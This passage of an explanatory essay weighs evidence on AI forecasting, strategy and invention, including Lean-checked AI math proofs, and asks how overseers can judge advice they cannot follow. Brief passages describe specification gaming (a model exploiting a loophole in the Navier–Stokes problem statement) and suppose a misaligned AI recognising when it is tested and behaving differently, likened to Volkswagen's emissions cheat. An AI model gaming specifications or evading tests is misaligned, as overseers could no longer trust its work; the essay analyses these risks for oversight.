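Metaculus runs a contest that avoids most of these problems. It picks ten professional forecasters, or Pros, for their record on the site, and gives them the same questions as the bots in the same season. The Pros have three days for each question and can discuss it among themselves. The bots have an hour and a half and can't see the Pros' answers. For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus then compares the median forecast of the ten Pros with that of the ten best bots. If the event happens, the bots' score is

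$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{Pros}}}\right)$$

where each $p$ is the probability that the team gave the event. A negative score means that the Pros did better. Metaculus published the results up to spring 2026, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, added the latest season.

| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
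| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On yes-or-no questions, an average score of −20 corresponds to the bots giving the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. At −0.26, the difference is well under 1% and could easily be due to chance. The two seasons of results published since July have greatly weakened Good Judgment's point, which was fair when made that month, that Metaculus's Pros led the bots "by a large margin" in every contest.

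The best individual people may still be slightly ahead. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Metaculus found that the Pros were more accurate on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots had larger margins on the questions they won.

AI systems have roughly matched expert forecasters on questions that resolve within months, but nobody has shown that they are much better. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events. Whether AI systems will surpass human forecasters depends partly on how much of the future anyone can predict.

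Even if AI systems only match human forecasters, they could change how institutions make decisions, because they are so much cheaper. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the startup FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Hedge funds are the quickest to buy AI forecasts, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, and the startup Mantic has also worked for the British government.

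Speed probably also explains how one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. His system could search hundreds of markets every week for mispriced bets, so it didn't need to be far more accurate than a good human trader. He told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't do it again because his AI had already taken the easy money.

### Why a good forecast may not be good advice

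An overseer choosing between options usually needs a conditional forecast, such as the chance of a recession if the government raises taxes. Around November 2025, FRI tested AI systems on such questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary forecasting questions. In conversations reported by Astral Codex Ten, people at FRI said they expect gradual improvement and still consider the systems worse than top superforecasters. They would not guess how AI compares with the average smart person.

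Cassi disagrees and is confident in its conditional forecasts, which it already sells to institutions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*. These sales show demand for the forecasts, but they don't show that the forecasts are accurate.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can be bad advice. Suppose a finance ministry is deciding whether to rescue a bank. Governments mostly rescue banks that are already in trouble, so rescued banks may fail more often than others even if rescues help. The ministry could ask an AI system how likely the bank is to fail if the government rescues it, get a high number, and wrongly conclude that it should stay out. The number it got was

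$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{rescue})$$

but the number it needed was

$$P(\text{failure} \mid do(\text{rescue}))$$

The "do" marks a causal question: what would happen if the ministry stepped in, whatever condition the bank was in beforehand? If $z$ stands for the bank's condition, and $z$ covers everything that affects both the chance of a rescue and the chance of failure, the ministry can get from one to the other by calculating

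$$P(\text{failure} \mid do(\text{rescue})) = \sum_z P(\text{failure} \mid \text{rescue}, z)\,P(z)$$

One way to forecast whether a bank will fail is to make a separate forecast for each condition the bank could be in, then average the forecasts, weighting each by how likely that condition is. Ten yes-or-no facts about the bank give $2^{10}$, or 1,024, combinations. No ministry would ask human forecasters for that many forecasts, but an AI system could easily produce them, which could give it an advantage over people. The method still fails if somebody leaves out an important fact, such as a run on deposits that hasn't reached the news.

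Causal forecasts are difficult to test because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. For its questions about policy changes on the Chinese social network Weibo, *No Note Is an Island* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate activity without each change, so the correct answers are themselves estimates. FRI is instead using Freeciv, a computer strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see the effect. This is a start, though AI systems that separate cause from coincidence in Freeciv might not do so in politics.

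Competent AI forecasters are also too new to have a record over even a few years. The Metaculus Cup covers four months, whereas a pension reform or a power station has effects for decades.

Forecasters also struggle with events that have few precedents. Superforecasters, both human and AI, have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI, possibly because they usually start from how often similar things happened in the past and adjust slightly. This method works badly when the past is a poor guide. A government planning around a new technology would have the same problem.

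Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked two AI forecasters for the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, a cause his movement had put money and effort into. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. He decided that the question was probably outside what such systems are good at, but admitted that it looked bad to reject their forecasts the first time they contradicted his views. Without the forecasters' record on similar questions, he had no good way to tell whether rejecting them was sensible.

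### Ranking thirty ventures

In a 2026 study, Felipe Csaszar and colleagues asked people and language models to predict which of 30 American technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. The projects were still raising money, so no model could have seen the results in its training data. The models compared the projects two at a time, and the researchers turned these comparisons into rankings. The human judges were 346 experienced managers and three investors with business degrees.

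The ranking by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.74 with the final results. The human evaluators' correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, and combining human judgement with the best model's did not help.

This task is closer to strategy than predicting oil prices is, because choosing which venture to back is a real decision. But 30 projects on one website is a small sample, and raising money on Kickstarter doesn't show that a company will last. The people and the models also only had to pick winners, not advise the founders of a struggling venture on what to do next.

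### What games supply and politics does not

AI systems have most clearly surpassed people at strategy in games. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to some commentators, and AlphaGo estimated that a human professional would play it about once in 10,000 times. Experts could not predict the move and at first did not follow it, but they came to see that it was strong as the game went on.

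Go players can see the whole board, but poker players can't see each other's cards, and a strong player has to bluff. The AI program Libratus beat four top professionals in two-player poker in 2017, and Pluribus beat top professionals in six-player poker in 2019. In Diplomacy, a board game about alliances in Europe before the First World War, players also have to negotiate. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero exchanged messages with people in 40 online games and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than once, which was very good but not superhuman.

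AI systems took longer to beat people at Stratego, a board game in which players can't see which of the enemy's pieces are generals and which are bombs, so the number of possible hidden positions is enormous. In late 2025, researchers reported that their program Ataraxos played far better than the best humans after training that cost only a few thousand dollars. Hidden information alone no longer keeps human strategists ahead of AI.

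Games, however, have fixed rules and a clear score, and they let a machine practice millions of times. In a trade negotiation, the other side can walk out or bring in a new ally, the two governments may disagree afterwards about who won, and neither can replay the talks to see which opening offer works best.

AI forecasters can practise on past events in a way that human forecasters can't. Developers can give a system only the information available before an event, ask for a forecast, then wipe its memory and try again with different instructions. This trains only prediction, because past events don't change in response to what the system does. A negotiating AI, for example, can't learn from old records how a rival would have answered an offer nobody made.

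### Running a shop and fighting a war on paper

To find out whether an AI system can carry out a long plan, researchers have to let it act for weeks. In 2025 Anthropic and the company Andon Labs put the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The model found suppliers for unusual requests, but it let staff talk it into discounts, sold metal cubes at a loss, and lost money overall. With newer models and better tools, the shop later became mostly profitable, though the agents were still too easily persuaded. One was ready to sign an onion futures contract until somebody pointed out that American law bans trading in them.

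Those models are well behind today's best, so their blunders are weak evidence of what current systems can do. The improvement within a year is perhaps more informative. But running a snack shop for employees of the company that made the models is an easy test, since nobody was trying to put the shop out of business and a bad month cost very little.

In early 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a study in which three language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models tried to deceive each other and reasoned about what the other side believed. In about 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. The models may have treated this as a move in a game where nobody dies, which could explain a choice that seems like terrible strategy. The results can't show whether the models are better or worse strategists than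 human leaders, because there is no real crisis to check their choices against.

AI systems are much better than human experts at many games with fixed rules, and about as good as them at forecasting events a few months away. In one small study, they were also better than people at ranking ventures. Nobody has reliably measured how well they predict the effects of a policy, forecast decades ahead, or carry out a plan for years against people who can change the rules.

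The evidence has this gap because researchers can measure strategic skill only where results arrive quickly and clearly. Overseers can check a system's record only under the same conditions. Before relying on an AI system's forecast of next month's interest rates, a minister can look up how often its earlier monthly forecasts were right. No such record exists for a thirty-year pension plan, but the system's success with interest rates may tempt the minister to trust it anyway.

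## Can AI systems invent things that nobody understands?

The argument's first premise also includes the claim that AI systems will surpass people at invention. Some inventions baffle experts at first but make sense once somebody explains them, as AlphaGo's 37th move eventually did. Others clearly work, although nobody knows why. For example, surgeons used ether for more than a century without knowing how it made patients unconscious. Sometimes nobody can even tell whether an invention works, so an overseer can't judge it by its results or by an explanation of how it works.

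Mathematics is the best place to start, although a proof isn't an invention in the everyday sense. AI systems have recently done impressive work in the field, and mathematicians can check a proof more strictly than anyone can check a machine or a medicine.

### Seven hundred manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an AI model that it had not made public. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it considered significant, grouped into 372 families. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

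About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. OpenAI warned that some of the other results might contain errors. Within a day of releasing the manuscripts, it withdrew three because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 more.

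Mathematicians have been slow to judge the remaining manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in number theory, his own field. Only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but also expects errors, possibly serious, among the proofs that nobody has checked in Lean. There seems to be no public count of how many of those proofs experts have confirmed.

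Poor writing makes the job harder. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), one mathematician calls some of the texts AI slop, and another says that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell how often the model produces a convincing but wrong proof.

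For most of the manuscripts without a Lean proof, then, even specialists don't yet know whether the invention works.

### What a Lean check guarantees

To use Lean, somebody writes the theorem as a formal statement and the proof as code. A small part of the program, the kernel, then checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. If $A$ stands for the axioms and $S$ for the formal statement, a successful check establishes

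$$A \vdash S$$

which means that $S$ follows from $A$. The kernel could have a bug, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof. A careless or even misaligned AI system can't get a false step past a sound kernel by explaining it persuasively.

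The check doesn't establish that $S$ means what people think it means. In Lean, for example, subtraction between natural numbers never goes below zero, so $2 - 3 = 0$. Someone who reads the formula $(a - b) + b = a$ as ordinary arithmetic will think it is always true, but in Lean it fails when $a$ is 2 and $b$ is 3. A person has to notice such differences. The check also doesn't show why $S$ is true or whether it was worth proving.

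The most striking use of Lean so far concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It is about the zeta function, which takes a number $s$ and returns another number. The inputs for which it returns zero determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread out. The hypothesis is that

$$\zeta(s) = 0 \text{ and } 0 < \operatorname{Re}(s) < 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

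where $\operatorname{Re}(s)$ is the first of the two parts that make up a complex number. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. He released 17 million lines of Lean code and no conventional paper.

Volunteers certified the proof a day later. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes four things they had to establish. The formal statement had to be correct, so they used one that experts had already vetted for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The code had to compile, which dozens of people confirmed. The theorem it proved had to be exactly Mathlib's statement, which two independent tools confirmed. Finally, several separate checkers had to accept the proof.

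According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the volunteers ran the checks on an inert export of the proof so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

No person has read the whole proof, and Alpöge can't fully explain it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he chose the approach but Claude supplied key steps, and that he wrote in a footnote that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was nevertheless 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things".

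This proof is probably the best counterexample to the argument's third premise, that people have no reliable way to evaluate choices they can't follow. Mathematicians can evaluate it very reliably, and they can also use it. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those theorems no longer depend on an unproved conjecture. One of OpenAI's manuscripts claims that the zeta function has no zeros whose real part exceeds 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis implies this, so the claim is true even if the manuscript's argument is wrong.

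The lack of understanding may also be temporary. It is fair to say that nobody understood the proof in its first week, but that may change within a decade. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already drafted an explanation of the methods, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), and Alpöge expects most of his argument to become unnecessary once somebody finds a simpler route.

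### The right proof of the wrong problem

The Navier–Stokes problem shows more clearly how a formal statement can differ from what people wanted proved. Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations to model how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians want to know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. Real water can't do this, so such a "blowup" would mean the equations had stopped describing the flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer, as it does for the Riemann hypothesis.

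On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that a blowup can happen. The work took some 10,000 AI agents 88 hours, and OpenAI published a 166-page paper with a Lean proof. Mathematicians generally accept the result because the Lean code compiled, but several who spoke to NPR found the paper close to unreadable. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complains that the paper doesn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones.

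The proof relies on a precisely contrived outside force that pushes the fluid. Clay's official statement of the problem allows such a force, but most experts had been trying to find a blowup without one. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* describes the force as a loophole that the model found and exploited. Three mathematicians have since proved that the blowup disappears if the force is removed, so nobody can extend OpenAI's method to the version without a force, which most experts care about more.

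Diego Córdoba, who helped to develop the approach, defends the force by pointing out that all the fluids we know of are under some kind of external force. Even so, the episode shows how a system can meet a specification exactly and still disappoint the people who wrote it. If a transport minister asks for the timetable with the fewest late trains, an AI system could comply by cancelling the trains that tend to run late. The minister would notice that quickly, but might not notice a similar trick in a plan too complicated to follow.

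A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not match the argument in its paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The result still stands, but the paper is less useful as an explanation of it, because its 166 pages present a different argument from the one the computer checked.

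Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled", but it has not awarded the prize. Its rules require general acceptance among mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the money. On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper claiming a blowup with no outside force. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, they did not release a data file needed to check a key step, so outsiders can't yet confirm the claim.

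Some experts have already approved a proof based on its formal statement. In October OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. A committee of five outside physicists accepted the proof on 10 November after checking that the Lean code addressed the right problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

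The physicists could test the proof's merits without relying on its source, so they were not deferring to the AI model. Reading a formal statement also takes far less work than reading its proof.

### "Simon says"

Mathematicians had a version of this argument in the 1970s over the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share one. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by reducing the problem to nearly 2,000 cases, which nobody could check by hand. A computer took more than 1,000 hours to check them.

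The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting this result meant changing what mathematicians counted as a proof. Mathematicians can normally go through a proof and see for themselves that it works. Tymoczko imagined a group of Martian mathematicians that includes a genius called Simon. At first Simon proves his results in the usual way, but later he announces some whose proofs are too long for the others to follow, and they get used to writing "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought that relying on a computer was like relying on Simon, and was reasonable only to the extent that people had independent grounds to trust the computer.

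Those grounds have since improved. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq, a program that does much the same job as Lean, so people no longer have to trust the software that Appel and Haken wrote. But there is still no short proof that a person could survey.

Tymoczko's worry applies more strongly to the Riemann proof in one respect. Appel and Haken understood their overall strategy and used the computer only to check cases. Claude contributed part of the strategy, and its human collaborator can't fully explain that part. But mathematicians need to take less on trust, because they can ignore anything Claude says about its proof and rely on the checkers.

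### Circuits, detectors and viruses

There is no equivalent of Lean for a radio or a virus. Engineers can simulate, build and measure a design, but even many measurements cover only the conditions they tested.

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used artificial evolution to configure a small corner of a reprogrammable chip. The circuit had to tell a slow electrical signal from one ten times faster. Thompson's program started with random configurations, kept those that did best, and mixed and mutated them for several thousand generations. The final circuit worked almost perfectly, without the clock that a human designer would have used to measure time. Some of its cells had no connected path to the output, yet it performed worse when Thompson disabled them.

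Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later explained much of the circuit, but not every physical effect involved. The circuit worked well only within a range of about 10°C, and less well when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip. The evolved design depended on quirks of that piece of silicon at the laboratory's temperature. An engineer who understood the design from the start could have predicted the problem, but someone who had tested it only at room temperature would have had no reason to expect it.

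Physicists have had more success understanding a machine's designs for gravitational-wave detectors, which use lasers to measure tiny distortions of space caused by events such as black hole collisions. In 2025 Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published 50 layouts that a search algorithm had found. In simulations, these layouts outperformed the best comparable human designs, and some could let physicists observe up to 50 times as much of the universe.

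The team could explain some of the layouts but not others, and published them all so that other physicists could study them. One early design looked alien, with an extra ring, kilometres long, in which light circulated before it reached the sensor. It made sense once Adhikari's group eventually recognised an idea for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades before but nobody had tried. Nobody has built any of the 50 designs, so the evidence that they work comes from simulations, though the physics in those simulations is well established.

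In 2024, Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton described an AI method for designing the metal structures that guide signals on wireless chips. Engineers normally assemble these structures from familiar parts. The AI method instead starts from the behaviour the engineer wants and produces irregular patterns that look almost random. The group had some of the chips manufactured, and they performed excellently in tests.

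Sengupta has said that people can't really understand these shapes. Engineers can't explain why a particular pattern has the form it does, but they know the equations that govern all such structures and can use them to calculate how any one will behave. Sengupta has also said that the method sometimes produces elements that don't work, which human designers have to correct. Simulations and bench tests reveal these bad elements, so the group can use designs it can't explain.

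In biology, people often can't calculate what a design will do, so they make many and test which ones work. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI models trained on DNA to write whole genomes for a virus that infects bacteria. They tested about 300, and 16 produced working viruses. One of these had a packaging protein that earlier researchers had tried and failed to transplant from a distantly related virus. Electron microscope images showed that the protein fits into the new virus but did not fully explain why this genome succeeded where the human attempts had failed.

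A discovery announced in September 2026 is harder to interpret because people disagree about who made it. Reuters reported that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. But a group in Copenhagen told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, people understood much about these enzymes before Claude worked on them, and the case is weak evidence that AI can make discoveries that humans cannot understand.

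### Nobody understood aspirin either

People have always used things they couldn't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation, and smiths made good steel long before anyone knew about its crystal structure. If testing was enough for aspirin, it may seem unnecessary to require explanations from an AI system.

This is largely right, and it counts against any claim that an invention is unsafe merely because nobody understands it. But testing works well only when the harms appear soon, often and visibly. Suppose that a drug injures one user in 10,000, and that the injury never happens otherwise. The chance that a trial with $n$ users will include at least one injury is

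$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^n$$

In a fairly large trial of 3,000 users, the chance is only 26%. Raising it to 95% takes about 30,000 users.

Even then, the researchers might see a single injury, and most injuries also have other causes. Suppose that one person in 10,000 suffers the same injury without the drug, so that the drug doubles the risk to two in 10,000. The researchers now have to compare users with non-users. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance, the number of people in each group has to be about

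$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} \approx 235{,}000$$

where $p_1$ is 0.0001 and $p_2$ is 0.0002. The whole trial would need about 470,000 people.

RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in babies, caused a harm of roughly this size. About 10,000 babies received it in trials before American regulators licensed it in 1998. Five of them developed a dangerous bowel obstruction, compared with one of about 4,600 babies who received a placebo, and chance could easily explain the difference. Reports of the obstruction accumulated after doctors had given the vaccine to hundreds of thousands more babies, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 1999. Later estimates put the risk at around one in 10,000. The trials of the next two vaccines against the virus each included more than 60,000 babies.

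RotaShield is partly a reassuring example. Regulators caught the harm within about a year because it usually appeared within two weeks of vaccination and sent babies to hospital. The case also shows that understanding how a vaccine works doesn't remove the need to test it. RotaShield's developers knew far more about how it worked than early users of aspirin knew about aspirin, but they still didn't foresee the obstruction.

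The harm from the synthetic hormone DES took much longer to detect. Starting in the 1940s, American doctors prescribed it to prevent miscarriages. In 1971 a team in Boston linked it to a vaginal cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it. About one exposed daughter in 1,000 developed the cancer, typically in her late teens or twenties, so even an enormous trial would have missed it unless the researchers had followed the children for two decades. The team noticed because this cancer was almost unknown in young women. If DES had slightly raised the rate of a common cancer instead, perhaps nobody would have made the connection.

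Many decisions that governments might hand to AI systems are more like DES than RotaShield. An AI-designed power grid could run well for years and fail in the kind of storm that comes twice a century. A country also has only one national grid, so nobody can compare the new design with the old one across a large sample of grids. If engineers understood why the design works, they could at least work out which storms to worry about.

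Tests can also fail because someone has rigged the product to pass them. Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and run cleanly only during them, so regulators' laboratory tests missed the excess pollution even though they measured the right pollutants. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, where one model emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

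Aspirin acts the same way whether or not it is in a clinical trial. But a misaligned AI system might be able to tell when people are testing it and behave differently, or might design a product that passes every test its overseers are likely to think of. A larger trial under the same conditions would not help, because the product would pass that too.

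## How far above human ability is there room to go?

Suppose an AI system gives a central bank slightly better advice than its best economist could. The bank's economists might miss a subtle point, but they could still follow most of the reasoning and catch a serious mistake. If the system were as far ahead of them as a chess engine is ahead of a beginner, their agreement would be weak evidence that the advice was good.

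The size of the lead also determines how much an overseer loses by refusing advice that nobody can understand. A cautious minister who uses the best human plan gives up little if the best possible plan is only slightly better, but if it is far better, refusing it could lead to avoidable deaths or a lost war. The argument's first premise therefore requires AI systems to be far ahead of people, which is possible only in tasks where people currently perform far below what is possible.

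### Errors that come from the world

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that few real tasks are like chess. Chess rewards very fast calculation, so engines far outplay people, and a person working with an engine can hardly do better than copy its moves. They accept that people have important limits, notably speed. But where a real task does need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, they say engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people keep control of the whole.

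In many other tasks, they think most of the remaining error comes from unpredictable events. A scandal that hasn't happened yet may decide an election, for example, and even a far more intelligent forecaster couldn't predict it three months ahead. They call this "irreducible error" and believe people already perform close to the limit it sets.

They also think AI should be compared with people who use AI, not with unaided people. Human biology has barely changed since prehistory, but better knowledge and tools have greatly increased human abilities, and AI is one more tool. If AI systems never get far ahead of people who use AI, controlling those systems becomes much easier.

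*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an online reply, objects that this is nearly true by definition, because every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the people who use it. Anyone with access to the best forecasting bot can match it by copying its answer, but copying the answer does nothing to check it. Oversight depends on whether people can improve on the AI's answer. People once did so in chess, and Kasparov argued until at least 2017 that a human and a computer together would beat the best computer alone. According to the reply, people had stopped adding anything by about 2013.

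### The prediction, clause by clause

Narayanan and Kapoor made their view testable by predicting that AI would "not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

The forecasting half has held so far, since bots have not opened a large lead over humans. By summer 2026 the best bots had matched Metaculus's professional forecasters, and the Forecasting Research Institute describes its own results as more consistent with parity than with outperformance. This is not strong evidence of a ceiling, because the bots were well behind a year earlier and may still be improving.

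The prediction applies particularly to teams, especially those with simple automated tools. Metaculus's contest against ten professionals is a reasonable test of the claim about teams. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* describes superforecasting as a team process and says that no leading AI laboratory has accepted the company's open invitation to a contest. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a team with AI tools beats the bots.

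The prediction is also limited to geopolitical questions, while the Metaculus Cup includes others, such as the price of oil. Alexander's best guess on Astral Codex Ten in July was that bots were very slightly ahead in finance and people were very slightly ahead in everything else. Some of AI's success may therefore be on questions the prediction doesn't cover.

No one has yet tested whether an AI system can talk people into something that really harms them, such as signing a bad contract, and researchers could hardly run such a test ethically. In 2026, AI systems clearly outperformed champion debaters and professional canvassers, but only at shifting attitudes and raising donations of pennies. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier evaluation in which participants could give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often do so without any pressure.

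The persuasion results count against the theory behind the prediction. If skilled persuaders were close to the ceiling, an AI system should not have shifted opinions about one and a half times as far as elite debaters did. Its lead also disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, so speed seems to matter in a task where the theory implies that it shouldn't. Narayanan and Kapoor did say, though, that they weren't sure how much allowance to make for minor human limits such as a lack of patience. Several debaters writing together with a good search tool might also close the gap.

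Narayanan and Kapoor don't appear to have published a reply to these results. *At a glance* lists their main essays up to August 2026, and no title refers to the results, though some of them came out later. In September 2025, they answered Alexander's earlier criticism in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, explaining that irreducible error can change. They say that better polls reduce it and that AI could help people become better forecasters. They claim only that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't reward huge amounts of computation, so a well-trained team with fairly simple tools can get almost all of the available accuracy. This claim is more careful but also harder to refute, because any advance in AI may also raise the standard of human forecasting.

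### A perfect forecaster who scores 0.21

A small example shows what a ceiling looks like. Suppose that the true probability of an event is 70%, in the sense that no available information would support a better estimate. A perfect forecaster says 70%. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is then

$$0.7 \times (0.7 - 1)^2 + 0.3 \times (0.7 - 0)^2 = 0.21$$

A forecaster who says 60% can expect

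$$0.7 \times (0.6 - 1)^2 + 0.3 \times (0.6 - 0)^2 = 0.22$$

More generally, if the true probability is $p$ and the forecaster says $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1 - p) + (q - p)^2$$

The first term is the irreducible error and the second is the forecaster's own error. Even a superintelligence could remove only the second, which is 0.01 here.

For real-world questions, nobody knows the true probability $p$. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reported in April that superforecasters scored about 0.039 on market questions and the best AI about 0.059, and described the AI's error as about 50% larger. Without $p$, we can't tell how much of the superforecasters' 0.039 is irreducible, so these scores don't show how much better anyone could do.

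A difference of 0.01 is also hard to detect. In a contest of 50 questions like the one above, the forecaster who says 60% would beat the perfect forecaster about 22% of the time. Researchers would need about 660 such questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

A better forecast may make no difference to a single decision. If a city will build a flood barrier whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 50%, it will build whether the forecast is 60% or 70%. The better forecast helps only if the city's threshold lies between those two numbers.

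In repeated bets, the same difference can make someone rich. Suppose that a contract costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the event happens. The forecaster who believes 60% has no reason to buy it. The one who knows that the probability is 70% can stake a quarter of their money each time, which increases it by a sixth when they win and reduces it by a quarter when they lose. If they win 70 of 100 such bets, they end up with

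$$\left(\tfrac{7}{6}\right)^{70} \times \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{30} \approx 8.7$$

times what they started with. This is how the bot that started with $35 could make a fortune from a modest edge. The growth slows once other traders notice the same mispriced contracts, or when there are too few of them for a large sum. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports a more ordinary return by the startup FutureSearch, whose $100,000 portfolio on Kalshi grew by 6% between June and September.

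A small advantage at each step also compounds when a plan needs every step to succeed. If a plan has ten independent steps and a strategist gets each right 90% of the time, the whole plan works about 35% of the time. At 95% per step, it works about 60% of the time. The advantage shrinks if people can notice a failed step and repair it.

### Noughts and crosses, draughts and chess

In noughts and crosses, a careful child can learn to play perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against that child. Draughts is far harder, but the best human player, Marion Tinsley, was probably already close to perfect play. He lost fewer than ten games in about 40 years, and in 2007 researchers proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

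Chess players were much further from the limit of their game than some of them thought. In the 1920s the world champion José Raúl Capablanca worried that the best players had nearly exhausted chess, and proposed a larger board with extra pieces. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* uses handicaps to measure how far computers have since surpassed humans. When computers first overtook the human champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap was enough to give humans the advantage again. Now engines can give up about 2.4 pawns. A three-pawn advantage is roughly three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster.

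Experts also underestimated chess computers. *AI is Not Normal Technology* recounts that the chess master David Levy predicted in 1996 that Kasparov would beat Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won 4–2, then lost the rematch a year later. Levy had, however, won a bet he made in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years. His 1996 mistake was about how fast programmers would improve their machines, so it is weaker evidence than Capablanca's about how far chess skill can go beyond human ability.

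AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which Alexander helped to write, argues that some forecasting error is irreducible but that there is no reason to put the limit at the human level. An observer would have thought the best possible forecasters were professional pundits in 1980, individual superforecasters in 2010, and teams of superforecasters working without software in 2020. The essay compares treating the best human performance as the limit to learning that the fastest human runs 25 miles an hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light.

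This is a good reply to anyone who thinks people are exactly at the limit, but Narayanan and Kapoor say only that people are near it, as Tinsley was in draughts. They also expect people to make the kind of progress that comes from better teams and better software. Still, the history suggests that people are bad at judging how close they are to the limit.

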